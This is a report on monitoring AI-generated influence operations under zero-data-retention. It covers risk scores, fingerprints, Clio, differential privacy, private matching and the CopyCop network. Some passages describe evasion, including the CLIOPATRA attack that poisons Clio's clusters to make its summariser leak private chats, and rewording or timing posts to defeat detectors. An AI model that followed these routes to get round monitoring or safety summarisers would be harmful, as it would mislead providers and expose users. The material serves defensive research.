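Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing can compare requests only because somebody stores the full text. A provider could instead reduce each request to a small record while the model is answering, then delete the text. The record might be a risk score, a fingerprint of a repeated passage or a one-line summary. It would reveal less than the full text to a thief or a court, but it would also give investigators less evidence.

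### A running score for each account

The smallest useful record is one number per account. For each request, a classifier estimates how much more likely a persona network would be to send it than an honest account would, and the provider adds the logarithm of that ratio to the account's total. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, so in the earlier Bayesian example the provider could reach 99% by storing one number instead of 76 prompts.

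Providers already have most of what this requires. Microsoft scores customers on past classifier results, and Anthropic keeps such results under ZDR. But existing classifiers don't flag the Westhaven consultant's requests, so a provider would need a new one that gave slightly higher scores to posts in invented voices, including the game studio's posts.

A total also can't show whether the requests were related. If a customer disputes a ban, the provider has no text to check the score against. A high score is therefore a better reason to examine an account's next requests than to close the account.

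Keeping the whole sequence of scores would preserve a little more information. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) uses a similar approach to detect attackers who send a classifier a series of similar inputs to find one it gets wrong. The method tracks how the classifier's probabilities change from one query to the next, and can flag the attack early in the series. A persona operator isn't searching for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, though, so the consultant's posts probably wouldn't produce such a pattern.

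### Fingerprints of repeated text

A provider that stores a hash of a prompt can recognise the same prompt later without keeping the text. The provider would mix in a secret key before hashing, so that only someone with the key could check whether a hash came from a particular text. If the provider destroyed and replaced the key every 30 days, nobody could check the old hashes any more.

The Emirati operator's doctrine file would have produced the same fingerprint in hundreds of sessions. The 29 Bangladeshi accounts would have matched each other if their program used the same wording in every request. In the Kenyan case, the template stayed the same but the talking points changed, so the provider would have had to fingerprint each sentence or paragraph separately.

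Fingerprints of the model's answers could be even more useful. If OpenAI had kept only a keyed fingerprint of each "Fish Food" tweet, it could have hashed posts from X and found that six of them came from one batch. A provider under ZDR could check the posts in a tip the same way. But police with access to the key could also trace an anonymous leaflet to the account used to draft it.

Exact fingerprints stop working as soon as the text changes. If an operator adds one hashtag before posting, the hash of the post no longer matches the hash of the draft. The Westhaven residents already make the same complaint in different words, because twelve identical posts would be unconvincing. An operator can also have the model reword the instructions with almost no effort.

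A looser fingerprint can tolerate some rewording. One method breaks a text into overlapping three-word sequences and hashes each of them. "The new toll will hurt small boats" and "the new toll will ruin small boats" each contain five such sequences. The two sentences share two of the eight distinct sequences, a similarity of 25%. "Fishermen can't afford another harbour charge" makes much the same point but shares no sequences with either.

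The looser method also leaks more. Five thousand common words can form 125 billion three-word sequences, and someone with the key could hash all of them on a modern graphics processor in minutes. They could then identify many of the stored sequences and join the overlapping ones to reconstruct text. Keeping only a few sequences from each text would make this harder, but would also make the comparison less accurate.

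A provider can match texts by meaning using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. All three complaints about the toll would probably have similar embeddings, but so would a complaint from a real resident of Westhaven. Anyone with the same embedding model can also test guesses about the text against a stored embedding, and an approximate guess is enough to reveal the subject.

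### Clio

Anthropic has used embeddings to find coordinated accounts. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups millions of conversations by subject so staff can study how people use Claude without reading their conversations.

Clio works in five steps:

1. A small Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted. It leaves out names and other identifying details. One of the consultant's requests might become "write a social media post opposing a local fee in the voice of an older tradesperson".
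2. Clio turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers and groups those that are close together.
3. A larger Claude model writes a title and description for each group, or cluster. It sees a sample of summaries from the cluster and some from just outside it, so that it can describe what sets the cluster apart.
4. Claude sorts the clusters into broader categories.
5. Analysts explore the results on a map or as a tree.

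Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20 broad ones, compared with 5% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so covering the copywriting app's 200,000 monthly requests might have cost around $100.

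Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The models that write the summaries and the cluster descriptions leave out private information, another model removes any description that still contains some, and Clio discards clusters below a minimum number of accounts or conversations. Anthropic didn't publish these minimums. It also kept the number of clusters secret, because an operator could use that number to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed.

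In a privacy test on 5,000 conversations, an AI auditor found information that could identify a person or specific group in about 10% of the original conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was right on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples.

These protections would hide the consultant, whose 76 requests came from one account. Anthropic therefore turns off the minimums and the final audit for safety work, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts. Clio found a group of accounts generating search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. Another group used an identical, complex prompt for sexual role-play. Some of the abuse Clio found was in formats that simple text matching would have missed.

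Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about American politics and then ran Clio on them. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was general campaign work, which its rules prohibited.

But Clio starts with conversations that Anthropic can process, and Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements even from safety runs. In principle, a provider could summarise each request while it was in memory and then delete the original. It would then have 76 short descriptions of the consultant's requests, without the names of the town or the residents.

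That would probably be enough to raise suspicion, but not to justify a ban. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's clusters by hand, about 3% of the conversations in each cluster didn't clearly belong there. Anthropic's staff read the original conversations before removing anyone, which they couldn't do under ZDR because the conversations wouldn't be stored.

### An audit and an attack

In 2026, research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the conversations came only from individual subscribers and free users, not business or API customers.

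Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the published clusters. The team couldn't, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description included distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise its minimum number of users per cluster. The finding also suggests that detecting persona networks this way could produce false alarms, since many unrelated people can send the same distinctive text because they use the same tool.

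In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success attacking a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They added conversations designed to join the same cluster as a target's conversation and make the summarising model reveal the target's contents. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of invented medical chats, and the histories they extracted were almost never wrong. Automated privacy checks failed to detect major leaks.

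Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the attacker's conversations would have to get through random sampling as well as automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that malicious users reportedly already send AI companies as many conversations as the attack would need, and that the Imperial audit didn't test this method. The experiment shows that the privacy of a written summary depends partly on whether someone can manipulate the model that writes it, though it doesn't show that anyone has extracted data from the live system. A persona operator might use the same weakness to make the model summarise a batch of political posts as dialogue for a novel.

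### Differential privacy

Differential privacy avoids this dependence by limiting mathematically how much one record can affect a published result. Suppose M is a procedure that includes some randomness, and x and x′ are two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E:

P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) is in E) + δ

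If δ is zero and ε is 1, adding or removing one record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. If ε is 0.04, the limit is 1.04 times. A small nonzero δ allows rare exceptions to these limits.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, is an alternative to Clio that uses differential privacy. It adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. A language model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most common keywords to the model that writes the cluster's description.

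The summarising model never receives a user's words, so nobody can make it repeat them. But the researchers aimed for a list of only about 200 keywords, which is unlikely to include "Westhaven" or "harbour toll".

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. The total ε was at most 0.04, which is very strict, but this guarantee protects one conversation rather than one person. For someone with 76 conversations in the data, it could weaken to an ε of about 3, which means that including their conversations could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to 21.

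Google also uses differential privacy in its products. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes a search for words that many people type but that aren't in their devices' dictionaries, a task fairly close to looking for repeated templates. For the Recorder app on Pixel phones, a language model sorts transcripts by topic inside a trusted execution environment, and Google receives only noisy totals. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, point out that even a question designed to single out one user wouldn't reveal that user's answer. This reassures the app's users but would seriously limit anyone trying to find the operator of a persona network.

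### A worked example

Suppose a provider fingerprints the instructions in each request and counts how many accounts use each template. Each account is counted once per template, however often it uses that template. The provider then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, which usually changes the count by one or two. If the result is 20 or more, the provider raises an alarm.

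If each account contributes to only one template, this gives an ε of 1. The noise lowers a count by at least t with probability ½e^−t, and raises it by at least t with the same probability. The provider will miss a template used by 29 accounts only if the noise is below −9, which has a probability of about 0.00006.

| Who uses the template | True count | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One account, 50 times | 1 | About 3 in a billion |
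| One consultant with 12 accounts | 12 | 0.02% |
| An operator with 20 accounts | 20 | 50% |
| An operator with 29 accounts | 29 | 99.994% |
| 400 people copying a popular prompt | 400 | Almost 100% |

An account that uses a template 50 times counts as one and goes undetected. Counting requests instead of accounts wouldn't solve this, because one account could then change the total by 50, and the provider would need noise with a scale of 50 to give the same protection. It would have to set the alarm at 450 requests to keep the probability of a false alarm for an unused template at 0.00006, and an account with 50 requests would have only about a 0.02% chance of triggering it.

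This limitation comes from the guarantee, which prevents any one account from affecting the result much. Of the ten operations in the earlier table, only three involved several provider accounts: the Bangladeshi operation, "Data Center Bandwagon" and the International Burke Institute case. Counting templates by account would probably have missed the other seven.

The example also makes detection look easier than it would be, because an account may use many templates. If each account could contribute to ten templates, the provider would need noise with a scale of 10 to keep ε at 1, and it would miss the 29 accounts about 20% of the time. Releasing a new count every day would also weaken the privacy guarantee, because the ε values add up.

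Popular lawful templates would cause most of the alarms. Tucker-Ray and colleagues identified 375 clusters related to social media trends, each with at least 50 conversations. In one, people asked for pictures of themselves crying with celebrities in convenience stores. Many had probably copied their prompts from posts. A school worksheet or a widely used app could generate just as many matches. The provider could ignore templates it knew to be harmless, but somebody would have to read each new one to decide.

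After an alarm, the provider would know that a template was common but not which accounts had used it. It could look them up if it had kept a list of accounts for each fingerprint, but that list would not be differentially private. The provider may need a similar record anyway to avoid counting an account twice.

The provider could instead watch for the template's fingerprint in new requests. When a request matched, the provider would briefly have the full text again and could check it more carefully before deciding whether to flag it. This would work under ZDR as long as the operator kept using the template, but it would not recover any earlier posts.

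### Whether a derived record breaks the promise

A provider that keeps only a score or a fingerprint can truthfully say it has kept no prompts. OpenAI's terms exclude only customer content from the abuse-monitoring logs, so a score fits them fairly easily. The terms don't make clear whether a fingerprint or a summary also counts as metadata rather than content, and a customer might reasonably regard a one-line summary of a confidential letter as content.

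A better test is what someone could learn from the record. Anthropic applies three criteria to the research data it publishes, taken from draft guidelines by the European privacy regulators' board. The data must not single out a person, allow anyone to match it with other information about that person, or support a specific conclusion about them. A provider's internal records don't have to meet these criteria, which are for anonymous data, but the criteria show how much the records differ. The judgments in the table are the author's.

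| Record | Singles out an account? | Can someone match it to a known text? | What it reveals about the account | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running score | Yes | No | How risky its requests look | Microsoft scores customers this way |
| Keyed exact fingerprint | Yes | Yes, with the key and the exact text | Whether it sent or received that text | No known use for ZDR traffic |
| Embedding | Yes | Yes, even with an approximate text | Subject, and perhaps some wording | Clio, but not for ZDR customers |
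| Summary of one conversation | Yes | Sometimes | Subject and purpose | Clio, but not for ZDR customers |
| Noisy count of accounts | No | It may show that the text is common | Almost nothing | Google, for product research |

The New York Times case suggests why customers might object to fingerprints. If OpenAI had kept fingerprints of its models' answers, the publishers could have asked it to hash passages from their articles and look for matches. The fingerprints would then have been evidence, and a court could have ordered OpenAI to preserve them. A running score would have been of little use to the publishers.

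Providers could avoid much of the argument by stating in the contract which derived records they keep, for how long, and who holds the key. A bank might accept a risk score that expires after 30 days but refuse embeddings of its lawyers' letters.

### Matching signals between companies

No provider can count templates that its competitors receive. Two providers could compare fingerprints without exchanging their full lists by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the items two lists have in common. *Privacy-Friendly Collaboration for Cyber Threat Mitigation* (2014) proposed it for organisations that want to share information about cyberattacks.

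In a common version, each company scrambles its items with its own secret key, using a method that gives the same result whichever key comes first. Suppose a provider and a social media company want to compare biographies. The provider sends its scrambled list, and the social media company scrambles it again and returns it in the same order. The social media company also sends its own scrambled list, which the provider scrambles again. Any biography on both lists has the same doubly scrambled value, so the provider can see which of its biographies match but can't read the social media company's other biographies.

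If the social media company shuffles the provider's list before returning it, the provider learns only how many biographies match. If eleven out of twelve matched, that would justify a closer look, and no one would have revealed a name yet. The 2014 paper also describes a version that reveals only how similar the two lists are overall.

Other versions work with more than two companies. The 2023 survey *Federated Analytics* describes ways to combine several organisations' blacklists privately. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a method that reveals an item only if enough participants have it. This might help if the consultant pasted the same talking points into four writing apps whose makers kept separate records, but not if each app received three different residents and a reworded brief, because no fingerprint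 would appear on more than one list.

Cryptography also can't ensure that companies submit honest lists. A company could add texts that it had only guessed, such as a leaflet by the five government critics, to find out whether another company's users had written them. Popular prompts would match as well, so the companies would still need to agree on which matches to investigate.

AI companies don't appear to use private matching for abuse signals yet. The survey cites Apple's system for detecting child abuse images in iCloud Photos as a real-world application of a related method, but Apple abandoned it before launch. Google has come closer. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system that combines encrypted reports from many phones. Google plans to use it to measure the performance of Android's safety classifiers without seeing the content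 that triggered them. It added the encryption partly because researchers regularly find new weaknesses in trusted execution environments. But the system produces only totals, so it can't identify an offender.

Tetali, of OpenAI, calls privacy-preserving safety checks "an open area of exploration". For now, a company that discovers a persona network usually has to tell another company directly what it found.

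## How much of the problem lies in the zero-retention blind spot?

All these ways of monitoring ZDR customers cost money and reduce privacy somewhat, so it matters how many persona networks use ZDR. OpenAI and Anthropic are best placed to know, but they don't give a figure in their five threat reports from 2026. They also don't describe any of the eighteen influence operations in those reports as having run on a ZDR account, or state how much of their traffic ZDR covers. The closest documented case is the intermediary platform that hid virologists' requests behind a ZDR service. It shows that some people seek out ZDR for concealment, but it didn't involve fake people.

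None of the eighteen cases is known to have involved ZDR, but this is weak evidence about how many persona networks use it, partly because the reports seldom mention retention settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of all persona networks use ZDR. If providers caught them as easily as other networks, a random set of eighteen caught networks would have only about a 2% chance of including none that used ZDR. If providers were a tenth as likely to catch them, the chance would be about 64%.

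### A rough estimate

Estimating how many networks ZDR hides requires three numbers: how many networks use a provider's model, how many of those have ZDR, and how many of the ZDR networks the provider would have caught if it had kept an ordinary log. The table applies two sets of guesses to 1,000 hypothetical networks.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that use a provider's model | 700 | 700 |
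| Of these, networks with ZDR | 7 (1%) | 140 (20%) |
| Of these, networks that only a log would expose | 2 (30%) | 70 (50%) |

The published evidence can't rule out either column. The third row matters as much as the second, because a log is useful only if somebody searches it in time. In both columns, another 300 operators run their own models, so no change to ZDR would affect them.

### Reasons to think the gap is small

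OpenAI and Anthropic approve ZDR customers themselves, so applying invites a closer look at the account. Many operators in the threat reports were trying to avoid that kind of attention and had little reason to apply. The Iranian institutions used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide their location, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" also reached ChatGPT through VPNs.

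Ordinary accounts are also easy to replace. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that tried to use the company's models again a year after OpenAI exposed it. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Opening another account is probably less trouble for these operators than negotiating a contract.

Social media companies can also find a network whatever agreement its operators have with an AI provider. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI noticed that X appeared to have independently suspended a group of linked accounts. The accounts were new, had few or no followers and had posted very little, so X may not have needed to know who wrote their posts.

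### Reasons to think it is large

Companies are the operators who could most easily get ZDR, and Anthropic lists influence sold as a service first among the trends in its September report. The Istanbul company behind the Malaysian platform presented the platform as a defence against disinformation and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. A provider's sales team might have taken the company for a security firm with government clients, a plausible kind of ZDR customer.

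In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The project also included more than 255 synthetic social media accounts, and the user asked Claude to write posts in the voices of people on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic doesn't think anyone had used the accounts yet. "Stop News" also looked to OpenAI like the work of a marketing company. An agency with real clients can give an honest reason for wanting ZDR, such as an unannounced product, and then use the same account for a fake campaign.

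Operators who automate their work tend to need the API, where ZDR is available. OpenAI banned one API customer along with a cluster of ChatGPT accounts for running a fake dating agency from Cambodia. The agency's chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and referred men in Indonesia to human scammers, who probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI doesn't say that this customer had ZDR.

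Some operators could get ZDR without anyone approving them. They might use an app whose maker has it, choose one of the models that Amazon offers without storage, or steal a key from a customer who has it. Anthropic describes an attacker, probably linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters, who stole an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key's owner had ZDR, it would have covered the attacker's requests too.

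The low guess probably fits the past better, mainly because ordinary accounts have been easy to get and replace. But if identity checks make those accounts harder to replace while ZDR spreads to more products, operators will have more reason to look for an approved customer to hide behind.

### CopyCop and models that operators run themselves

An operator can avoid providers altogether by downloading a model and running it on a suitable computer. Some developers, including Meta with its Llama models, make this possible by publishing the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Under ZDR, a provider still runs its classifiers, knows who pays and can close the account. If the operator runs the model, nobody else can do any of this.

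The best-documented example is CopyCop, a Russian influence network that researchers also call Storm-1516. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, counts more than 300 websites that the network set up between January and September 2025. Most posed as local news outlets, and some had fake journalists. Recorded Future thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence.

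Several clues suggest that CopyCop runs its own models. Dougan showed French television a script that called Ollama, a program for running models locally. A web address linked to Dougan briefly hosted a login page for a similar tool. One article included a stray message giving January 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff. From this and Dougan's remarks about an "uncensored" Llama, Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop probably used one of two modified versions of Llama 3 that no longer refuse requests.

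In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites and had seven models rewrite them, along with 2,385 articles from the French press. The test assumes that a model changes AI-written text less than human writing. All three Llama models that Recorded Future had suspected changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles, as expected. But a model that nobody had suspected, from the French company Mistral, showed the biggest difference. Google's Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more than the press articles, and Alibaba's Qwen showed no clear difference.

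These results support the Llama theory without ruling out Mistral, and they can't show whose computer the model ran on. The case for self-hosting still depends mostly on Dougan's script, the login page and American reports that Russian military intelligence paid for the servers.

Icard and colleagues also found leaked instructions on 50 of the 84 sites. In one article, the model had left a ten-point checklist confirming that it had removed references to other media, condemned President Macron and written positively about Putin. The researchers used another AI model to find the leaks and didn't check its results against human judgments, so the count is approximate. A provider might have found something similar to the checklist in a log, but outsiders saw it only because CopyCop didn't remove it before publishing the article.

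Recorded Future thinks that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain some of these mistakes. But the suspected models are small, with about eight billion parameters, so CopyCop's trouble with long, formatted articles doesn't show that larger downloadable models would struggle with them. Short posts are also easier to write than long articles.

Despite the mistakes, CopyCop has become a major source of Russian disinformation. For 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, attributed 24 large-scale false narratives to Storm-1516 and 15 to the state outlets RT and Sputnik combined, according to the Odessa Journal.

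### What stricter retention would change

If every provider ended ZDR, CopyCop could carry on because it runs its own models. Some operators who now use ZDR might also switch to their own models. In the high guess, 140 networks have ZDR and logs would expose 70 of them. If half of the 140 switched, logs would expose only 35. Providers would also be unable to run classifiers on the 70 that left, refuse their requests or collect new billing records on them.

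The campaign against Sanae Takaichi shows that investigators can benefit when an operator keeps coming back. The user returned to ChatGPT after a refusal, which is how OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead. If fear of logging had kept that user away altogether, OpenAI would probably have learned nothing about the wider programme.

But not everyone who could switch does. According to OpenAI, China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese models. Even so, the operators of the two Chinese clusters that OpenAI exposed in June used ChatGPT on accounts without ZDR. OpenAI can't tell why. The operators may have wanted better English or found ChatGPT convenient, but the risk of leaving a record evidently didn't deter them.

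Dougan complained that Western models were biased against Russia. CopyCop may therefore have chosen its own models because it disliked the Western models' answers, rather than to avoid being logged. An operator with that motive might leave a provider because of refusals even if the provider stored nothing.

Stricter retention would therefore work best against people who value a better or more convenient model over secrecy, and worst against well-funded groups with their own servers. Honest customers, such as hospitals, can also switch to running their own models to avoid a 30-day log. The provider then can't see their requests either, though those requests are unlikely to involve a persona network.

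### What others can find after publication

Public posts give other people a chance to find a network, whichever model its operator uses. In *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026), researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, uncovered more than 330 previously unreported fake accounts this way. The accounts, probably linked to China, blamed Donald Trump for the fentanyl crisis and called Takaichi a corrupt militarist, among other claims.

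Many AI-written campaigns are careless. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed well-known operations for Graphika, a company that investigates online manipulation. They found that AI had made the operations faster and larger, but the content was still poor, with bad grammar, watermarked profile pictures and prompts left in articles. They think such signs make the operations easy to identify. However, a review of operations that researchers caught can't show how many better ones they missed.

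An experiment can avoid this problem because the researchers know which accounts are fake. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) used real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels, collected during the Israel–Gaza and Israel–Iran conflicts. They added fictional campaigns of five to twenty fake channels and had a language model write all the posts. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four that pushed the campaign's message.

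A detector that matched identical text found copied posts perfectly but did no better than chance once the model reworded each one. Another that flagged channels posting at the same moment failed when the campaign spread its posts over six hours. An operator can make both changes with almost no effort.

A third detector used multilingual embeddings to compare the meaning of posts. It found every campaign that pushed its message four times a day. If a campaign had ten fake channels, for example, about nine of the ten channels the detector ranked as most suspicious were fake, even when half the campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

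The detector did much worse with quiet campaigns. In the hardest test, ten fake channels each made a vague claim once a day in their own style. The detector still ranked them above most real channels, but on average only 0.3 of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious were fake, about as many as a random pick of ten would include. Twelve residents of Westhaven who each complained about the toll once a day might be just as hard to find.

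Antonakaki and Ioannidis also calculated how many real channels the detector would flag if they lowered its threshold enough to catch eight of those ten fake ones. It flagged about 17%, or roughly 30 channels. The rate was 27% for channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels, and zero for the eight Israeli channels. The detector tended to mistake real channels for a campaign when they repeated the same sources or echoed each other. A social media company that acted on these results without checking them would penalise some political groups far more than others.

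These detectors used only public messages. A social media company can also compare login addresses and see who administers a page, as Meta could in the "No Bell" case, so it may do better. Telegram moderates little and publishes no data on what it removes, so outsiders can't check how well it does.

Detection may become harder as more ordinary people write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulation in which a language model wrote the innocent channels' posts. By the researchers' measure, those channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones did, and none of the detectors could pick out the campaigns. The simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because real channels don't all use the same model to react to the same headlines.

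### What late detection loses

By the time outsiders find a network, many people may have seen its posts. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* describes three fake videos from June and July 2026 about a new AI data centre. The first imitated the news site TechCrunch and warned of an earthquake. CopyCop had registered the video's web address only three days earlier, so outsiders had little time to spot the site before it was used. Few people watched that video, but the third, a fake Iranian threat to attack the centre, received more than 1.6 million combined views.

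One post accounted for over 1.4 million of those views. It came from an account that Recorded Future had already identified as regularly spreading CopyCop's material. Researchers had therefore recognised part of the network before the video appeared, but couldn't remove the account themselves. Recorded Future doesn't say which model CopyCop used for these videos, so it is unclear whether any AI provider had a chance to stop them.

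View counts can also overstate the harm. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little sign of genuine engagement. They also describe the response to CopyCop's posts as minimal, whereas Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories regularly attract real users. Both could be right if few people read CopyCop's fake news sites but many see the same stories when popular accounts share them.

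A provider can sometimes act before a network has an audience. Anthropic says it stopped the French agency's network at that stage, and it banned the account linked to S2T while the project was still a pilot. Anthropic could also name the French agency, whereas the FDD researchers could say only that the network they studied was probably connected to China. Outsiders can sometimes identify an operator, but identifying Dougan took journalists, researchers and governments years of work.

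Some persona networks keep most of what they write private. The dating apps and the Iranian exile group's impersonation of an activist both relied on private messages, so a researcher searching public posts would have found very little of either deception.
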